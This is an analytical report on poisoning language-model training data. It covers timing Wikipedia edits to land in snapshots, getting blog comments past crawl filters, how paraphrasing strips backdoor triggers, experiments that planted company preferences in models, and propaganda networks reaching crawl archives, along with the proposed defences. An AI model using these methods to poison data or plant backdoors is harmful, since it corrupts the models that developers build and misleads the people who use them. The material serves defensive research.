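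### Why smaller editions can be more exposed

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a multilingual dataset made from Wikipedia. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. In 22 of the 35 languages, the rate was higher than in English.

The researchers attribute this mainly to timing. A smaller edition takes less time to copy, which limits how far off the prediction can be. It also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the copying speed more stable. Some larger editions, such as the Spanish and Italian ones, had rates similar to the English one. The researchers also suggest that attackers might choose languages with fewer moderators, where bad edits could last longer.

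The lowest rates don't necessarily mean that an edition is safe. The researchers used the times of edits to estimate when the software copied each article. In an edition with few edits, the range of possible times is wide, so their formula counts more attempts as failures. They think this explains the very low estimates for some small editions, including Slovak and Slovenian. The figures for individual languages are rough, because none of the researchers regularly edited any edition of Wikipedia and they chose the words that mark a reversion in each language from samples of comments. As in English, rate limits and bans would lower these figures.

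Models for other languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT, an early language model, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. If a language has little other text on the web, the same number of poisoned articles makes up a larger share of its training data.

### What 6.5% of Wikipedia is worth in a training set

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the 6.5% estimate by 4.3%, their figure for Wikipedia's share of Dolma, the public dataset they drew on. On this basis, they claim that tampering with Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of Dolma. Souly and colleagues repeat this figure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

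The 4.3% appears to be a mistake. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, which is 0.14%. Their share of documents is also 0.14%, or 6.2 million out of 4,367 million. Most likely, someone read 4.3 billion as 4.3%. With the corrected share, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.009% of Dolma, a thirtieth of the published figure.

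Repeating Wikipedia in the training data is unlikely to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training because they consider it reliable. But a developer would have to include it about 32 times for it to make up 4.3% of Dolma's tokens. Including it three times would raise the poisoned share to just under 0.03%. Zhang and colleagues add that the share could be larger if web pages in the dataset also contain copies of Wikipedia articles. A short-lived edit would reach those copies only if another website took its text from the poisoned snapshot or copied the live article before an editor fixed it.

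Wikipedia's share is even smaller in Dolma 3, a more recent version of the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts it at 0.067% of documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. This is a share of documents, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of tokens. Wikipedia's document and token shares were almost identical in the original Dolma because its documents averaged roughly 700 tokens, about the same as documents overall, but the two shares may differ in Dolma 3.

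The table includes two older training sets for comparison, using the figures Carlini and colleagues give for Wikipedia's share. The Pile is a public collection of text from 2020.

| Training set | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | over 75% of words | about 5% |
| The Pile | 1.5% | about 0.1% |
| Dolma, according to Zhang and colleagues | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| Dolma, according to its own token counts | 0.14% of tokens | 0.009% |
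| Dolma 3 | 0.067% of documents | 0.004% |

Even the 0.009% is probably too high, because Carlini et al. estimated a percentage of articles, while Zhang et al. and Souly et al. treat it as a percentage of tokens. The two percentages are equal only if the attacker replaces every word of each article they edit. A false sentence of 35 tokens is a twentieth of a 700-token article, so one such sentence in 6.5% of articles would make up only about 0.0005% of Dolma. Replacing whole articles would add more poisoned text, but editors would surely notice it sooner.

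The correction undermines the argument that Wikipedia alone could give an attacker 0.1% of a dataset like Dolma. It matters less for the gibberish backdoor, which had a clear effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. And if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, Wikipedia's small share of the dataset does little to hinder an attacker. In principle, an attacker could poison 6.5% of Dolma's Wikipedia documents, or about 400,000, far more than the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments. In practice, attackers are limited by how many edits they can make before Wikipedia blocks them.

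Some developers don't use the snapshots. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, DCLM and FineWeb consist entirely of pages from Common Crawl. Poisoning a Wikipedia snapshot would not affect either dataset directly.

### A random order or a day's delay

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences, both of which force the attacker to keep false text on a page for longer.

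The first defense is to copy the articles in random order. If the software took 24 hours and could reach the heron article at any moment, the attacker would have to keep the false sentence there all day to be certain of success. The researchers estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism, so an edit that lasted this long would have about a 10% chance of being copied. On this basis, they estimate that a random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

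The remaining 10.5% is larger than the estimated 6.5% that an attacker could poison without the defence because the 6.5% is a cautious estimate of what an outsider could have managed with imprecise timing. Without the defence, an attacker who knew the exact copying time could make an edit seconds beforehand and succeed almost every time. A random order would force even the most skilful attacker to guess.

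The 89.5% is probably a bit optimistic. By the researchers' figures, about 10% of reversions took more than a day. Those alone would bring the average to at least 2.4 hours, which leaves almost no time for the 22% that took between an hour and a day. The estimate also assumes that the attacker can't use a series of accounts to restore the text each time an editor removes it.

The second defence is to hold the snapshot for a while before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In the heron example, the software would still copy the false sentence at 9:00, but the editor's correction at 9:05 would remove it from the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The corrections would have to come from trusted editors, because otherwise an attacker could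 use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

A delay looks like the better defence, because it also works against someone with many accounts. Once the software has copied an article, putting the false sentence back on the live page achieves nothing. But neither defence helps if no editor notices the change, which is most likely with subtle errors in articles that few people watch.

### How Wikimedia makes its snapshots now

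Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the attack and their suggested defences, and researchers there acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since changed how it produces snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) decided to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones and recommend the new set as more stable. It also dropped the mid-month snapshot, so an attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. In its public record of the decision, it mentions neither a random order nor a delay for corrections.

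According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new software generates its files from a stored table of page content. Wikimedia scheduled it to run on the 1st of the month. The timing method from 2022 may not work on these files, because the timing now depends on when the table last took in a change to the heron article, not on when the export reaches that article. This doesn't necessarily make the attack harder. If the table has the same cut-off time for every article, an attacker would have to meet one deadline rather than predict millions.

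The old process is also still running. Wikimedia marks the older XML files as deprecated on its download page, but in January it said it had no plan to stop producing one of them, pages-articles. This file contains the current text of articles without earlier versions, which is normally what language-model developers want. Wikimedia announced no change to the order in which the old process copies articles.

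Developers can guard against frontrunning without waiting for Wikimedia to act. The new exports include a version with each article's full edit history. A developer could take every article as it stood a day before the history ends, then leave out any change that a trusted editor has since undone. This would have the same effect as a one-day delay but require a much larger download.

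## Posting on other people's web pages and surviving data filtering

To poison a Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker has to know roughly when Wikimedia will make it. Someone who leaves comments on strangers' blogs has no such date to aim for, because they don't know which pages a crawler will collect or which of those a developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimates how often such a comment would still reach a training set.

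The weakest outsider who could still poison a model is someone who posts on other people's web pages. They automate the posting, as comment spammers have done for years, and they can run the filtering software that open-data projects publish. They may want future models to repeat a claim to users, or just to work less well.

Suppose a stranger comments under a heron photograph on a blog that one make of binoculars is better than another. For the comment to enter a model's training data, the blog has to accept it, a crawler has to collect the page, and the comment has to survive text extraction and filtering.

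### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues call the chance of all this the inclusion probability, and calculate it as

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if the attacker can post on it. The comment is captured if it remains after text extraction. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to pages that passed the earlier stages.

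For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of those pages with poisoned ones, without posting anything on real websites. The poisoned comments were questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the text extractor used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, which discards menus and other clutter, and 71.9% of the comments survived.

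The last stage consisted of three filters from Dolma 3. The first applies simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses. The second keeps pages that appear to be in English. The third gives each page a quality score and compares it with a threshold for the page's topic. Only 5.5% of pages passed all three. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an inclusion probability of 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match its own stages.)

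At 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents, the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor, into the training set.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left, starting from 190,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | about 6,500 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | about 4,600 |
| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | about 1,300 |
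| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,500 times. They could avoid much of the loss at the English filter by skipping pages in other languages. If the filters act independently, this would reduce the number of comments to roughly 2,600.

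The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from 5.5%. They also had a language model rewrite poisoned comments over several rounds, telling it which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment barely changes the score. The filters also don't check facts, and one comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

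### How far to trust the 0.13%

The 3.4% is the least reliable of these figures, because the researchers counted a page as injectable if it showed signs of a comment system. An appendix to the paper suggests that this counts too many pages. Of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (22.6%) let people post without creating an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03% and would have to try more than 800,000 pages. This correction is rough, because the appendix lists more pages with comments than the main analysis scanned in total, so it must have used a different sample or method.

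A comment submitted through an open form may not be published, since a spam filter might block it or the blog's owner might have to approve it first. The researchers posted comments on their own test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in the appendix. The test copies accepted the comments, which then appeared in the extracted text. This shows that a published comment can reach the crawler, but not how many real blogs would publish it.

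The estimate also assumes that the crawler will return. Common Crawl had already collected every page in the sample, but a new comment can enter the training data only if the crawler visits again before somebody deletes it. The filtering figure comes from a single public pipeline, and the large AI companies may use different crawlers and stricter filters.

Comments are also much shorter than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in those documents. To match that total, an attacker would need 8,400 comments in the training set, which means posting more than 200,000. The filter test also used fluent questions and answers, so random characters might get through less often.

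Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would exceed the 0.067% of Dolma 3 that comes from Wikipedia. To reach 0.13%, though, the attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments. A monthly crawl has around two billion pages, so this would take nearly 70 million comments. A campaign of a few thousand comments is far more plausible but would affect a far smaller share of the data.

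### Why advertisements don't get in

An attacker can pay for ads to appear on thousands of sites without each owner's approval, so advertising might look like an easier way to put text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues tested this with ads that networks place automatically, excluding sponsored articles and other ads that a site's owner chooses.

Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the page's JavaScript. Automatic ads appear only when a browser runs that code. The researchers checked more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages, and 92.9% were empty. Most of the rest were impossible to classify, a few contained images, and none contained a text ad.

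Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most ad slots now filled, but 75.9% of the ads sat inside iframes, which are separate pages embedded in the main one. Browsers stop the main page from reading an iframe's contents. Another 5.6% had text that a crawler could read, but no advertiser had written any of it. About two thirds of these were topic suggestions from Google, and the rest were stray bits of code. Buying more ads wouldn't help an attacker, since the crawler can't read them.

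### Rewritten pages lose the gibberish and keep the opinions

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues added poison to pages that had already passed every filter, using the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues had used on pretraining data. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

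| Attack | What had to survive | Pages where it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Favouring one company over another | The claim | 65.3% |

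A paraphraser keeps the meaning of a text and discards odd wording. Triggers in these attacks are usually strings that are unlikely to appear in normal writing, so the paraphraser treats them as mistakes. About two thirds of the planted false claims survived because they were in ordinary English and their meaning was kept.

Rewriting the training text works best against gibberish poison, the attack with the strongest evidence that few poisoned documents are enough. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, about three of 250 poisoned documents would survive. An attacker could choose a trigger that reads more naturally, but the alternatives that researchers tried survived no more often.

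### What the comments do to a model

To test whether surviving comments would change a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 40 tokens per parameter from Dolma 3's web pages, twice the usual ratio. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens and favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

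For each pair of companies, the researchers wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the attacker's choice. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring one company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference, and clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on clean conversations and tested it again.

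The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score of a clean model of the same size.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
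| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The paper reports these results by poisoning rate, but the shift before fine-tuning follows the amount of poison much more closely. A larger model trained on more data, so the same rate gave it more poisoned tokens. Pairs of models that saw similar amounts of poison at different rates shifted by similar amounts:

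| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 |

All 15 combinations of size and rate fit this pattern fairly well. The shift grows with the number of poisoned tokens up to about 2.5 million and then levels off. Earlier evidence that the amount of poison matters more than the rate came mostly from backdoors, where almost no honest text contains the trigger. Here the clean data must have included honest text about Boeing and Airbus, and more of it for the larger models, but that text didn't dilute the effect. This may be because honest writers disagree about which company is better. A false claim about a settled fact might be harder to plant.

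These amounts are large for a commenter. For the largest model, 0.001% of the data was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the measured survival rates, the attacker would have to post more than 250,000 comments for that many to remain after filtering. The poison was also just 40 texts repeated many times. A developer could catch it by searching for repeated paragraphs, whereas the filters in the survival test removed only duplicate documents.

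Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The 65 million parameter model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest rate, but the two largest kept less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining two or three points could easily be chance. The researchers also tried less conspicuous poison, without the labels that mark a text as a conversation. It worked just as well before fine-tuning, but almost none of its effect remained afterwards in the two largest models.

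Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences did last into finished chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and measured preferences differently, and nobody has tested which difference matters. It is still unclear whether a comment campaign could give a finished chatbot a lasting preference.

### Defences against planted comments

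Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but didn't test them. Developers could remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This addresses the main weakness, which is that a bad comment can pass the quality filter because it appears under a good article. Removing every comment would stop the attack, but it would also discard a lot of honest discussion.

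Developers could instead give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of the same page from different crawls to find newly added text. Legitimate comments also appear between crawls, so this comparison can only identify text to investigate. It would probably be most useful for spotting the same claim appearing on thousands of unrelated pages at once.

Blog owners can require accounts, moderate comments and limit how quickly people can post. They already have a reason to do this, which is to prevent spam. So many of them use WordPress that a change to its default settings could close a large share of the open comment forms.

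### Propaganda that may target chatbots

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data from outside involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Its operators run their own sites, so they don't need to post on other people's. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

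In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that this material was probably flooding the training data of language models. Its case for intent is circumstantial. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a network of 182 domains and subdomains that published constantly and was so hard to use that it attracted few human readers. According to The Decoder, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, told a conference that more diverse information has more influence on "the training and the future AI". His remark shows that people in Moscow were discussing the idea, but it isn't an admission by the network's operators.

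The operators of a website that nobody reads might instead want to influence search engines, or to show their funders a large number of articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### Live search is a separate route

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. Many people took this as evidence of poisoned training data. Meduza made that claim in the headline of *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although the article quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy also described the network's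 articles as part of the chatbots' training data when summarising the test.

Retrieved data is what a chatbot finds when it searches the web to answer a question. The chatbot can read a false article and repeat it without the article changing its parameters. NIST calls this kind of access resource control, and an attacker can gain it much faster than they can poison a training set.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a 2026 hoax in which a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search, because a developer is very unlikely to have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model in a day.

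In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test, asking four chatbots the same 13 questions from two countries and repeating each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. The citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details that only Pravda had covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find nothing better (a data void), not because anyone had manipulated the models.

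They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. That way of counting could explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%, and so could the choice of questions. Their own test was small. Both teams tested chatbots that could look things up, so the results mostly reflect search and can't show what the models had learned in training.

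If a chatbot finds false articles by searching, its developer can immediately block the websites that published them. But blocking the websites doesn't help with articles the model has already learned from until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

### What has reached the crawl archives

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, provides direct evidence about training data. It found only 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later can therefore have learned very little from the site through Common Crawl, which is another reason to attribute their answers to live search. A year later, the archive held around 40,000 of the site's pages.

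Finding pages in an archive doesn't show that they reached a training set, although DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". If the pages passed filtering as often as the poisoned pages in the comment study, about 2,200 of the 40,000 would survive. News articles may pass more often than blogs, or less often if a developer blocks the domain. Even 2,200 articles wouldn't be comparable to 250 gibberish documents, because the articles have no trigger and honest reporting covers many of the same events.

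DFRLab couldn't test whether any model had learned from Pravda. Its method was to give a model the opening of an article and see whether it continued with the original text. This works best on a model without chat training, and the largest suitable one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed. The researchers tried older material instead:

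- An article from January 2023 by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, came back almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year.
- Text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, did not come back, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, did not come back either. Its pages load their text with JavaScript, so Common Crawl had saved empty shells.

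The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's training data, but not that its publisher was targeting models, since RT writes for people. The Doppelgänger result doesn't establish DFRLab's conclusion that Meta didn't train on the pages, because a model can train on a text once and still be unable to recite it. The Glassbridge articles depended on JavaScript, apparently by accident, and failed for the same reason as the advertisements. Press releases on Glassbridge's sites did not depend on JavaScript, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster. It might have learned that text from another site, though, because companies send the same press release to many outlets.

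The clearest evidence that propaganda affects models through training concerns ordinary state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) searched CulturaX, a public multilingual training set, for text that matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Commercial models given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase completed it 3–10% of the time.

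The researchers also continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents came after all the model's other pretraining, which is a better position than an outsider could expect. The state's influence on real training sets comes from decades of controlling what a country publishes, so it doesn't show what a stranger with a few thousand pages could do. It also isn't clear that the state was trying to influence models.

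At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, along with other websites under EU sanctions. They believed they were the first to filter a language model's training data for Russian state propaganda in this way. Blocking domains takes little effort and works well against a network that publishes on its own sites. It would miss the same text posted as a comment on someone else's blog, since no developer is going to block every blog where a propagandist might comment.

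### Website owners who poison their own pages

Some outsiders openly say they want to damage models, mostly because AI companies collect their work without permission. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool that slightly changes the pixels in their pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. It resembles the clean-label attacks on image classifiers, except that artists publish the pictures themselves and can't know who will collect them. Defences that disturb small pixel changes might weaken Nightshade too.

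Other tools are meant mainly to waste a crawler's time and computing power, and any harm to a model is a side effect. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?") describes Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless loop of links and meaningless text. *LLM Honeypotting* (Tamasevicius, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare launched a similar product, AI Labyrinth, in March 2025. It sends suspected crawlers to pages written by a language model.

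In July 2026, Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* reported that a small number of publishers and online shops were experimenting with such decoys. Simon Wistow, a co-founder of the network company Fastly, told Digiday that the aim was to make scraping more expensive. One version, though, serves plausible nonsense to spoil the answers of models that train on it or find it in a search. Wistow mentioned initial success at some large shops, but gave no measurements of any model.

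Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is the most explicit attempt to damage models through their training data. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code with deliberate errors. The project's website says its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and an anonymous source told *The Register* that they work for major US AI companies.

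Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of this material has reached a training set. The people who publish it can see that a crawler has visited, but not whether the developer kept the page. Rambler notes that the companies rarely comment and that they clean their data before training. OpenAI is one of the few to have acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoned pages, but that only confirms that people are publishing them.
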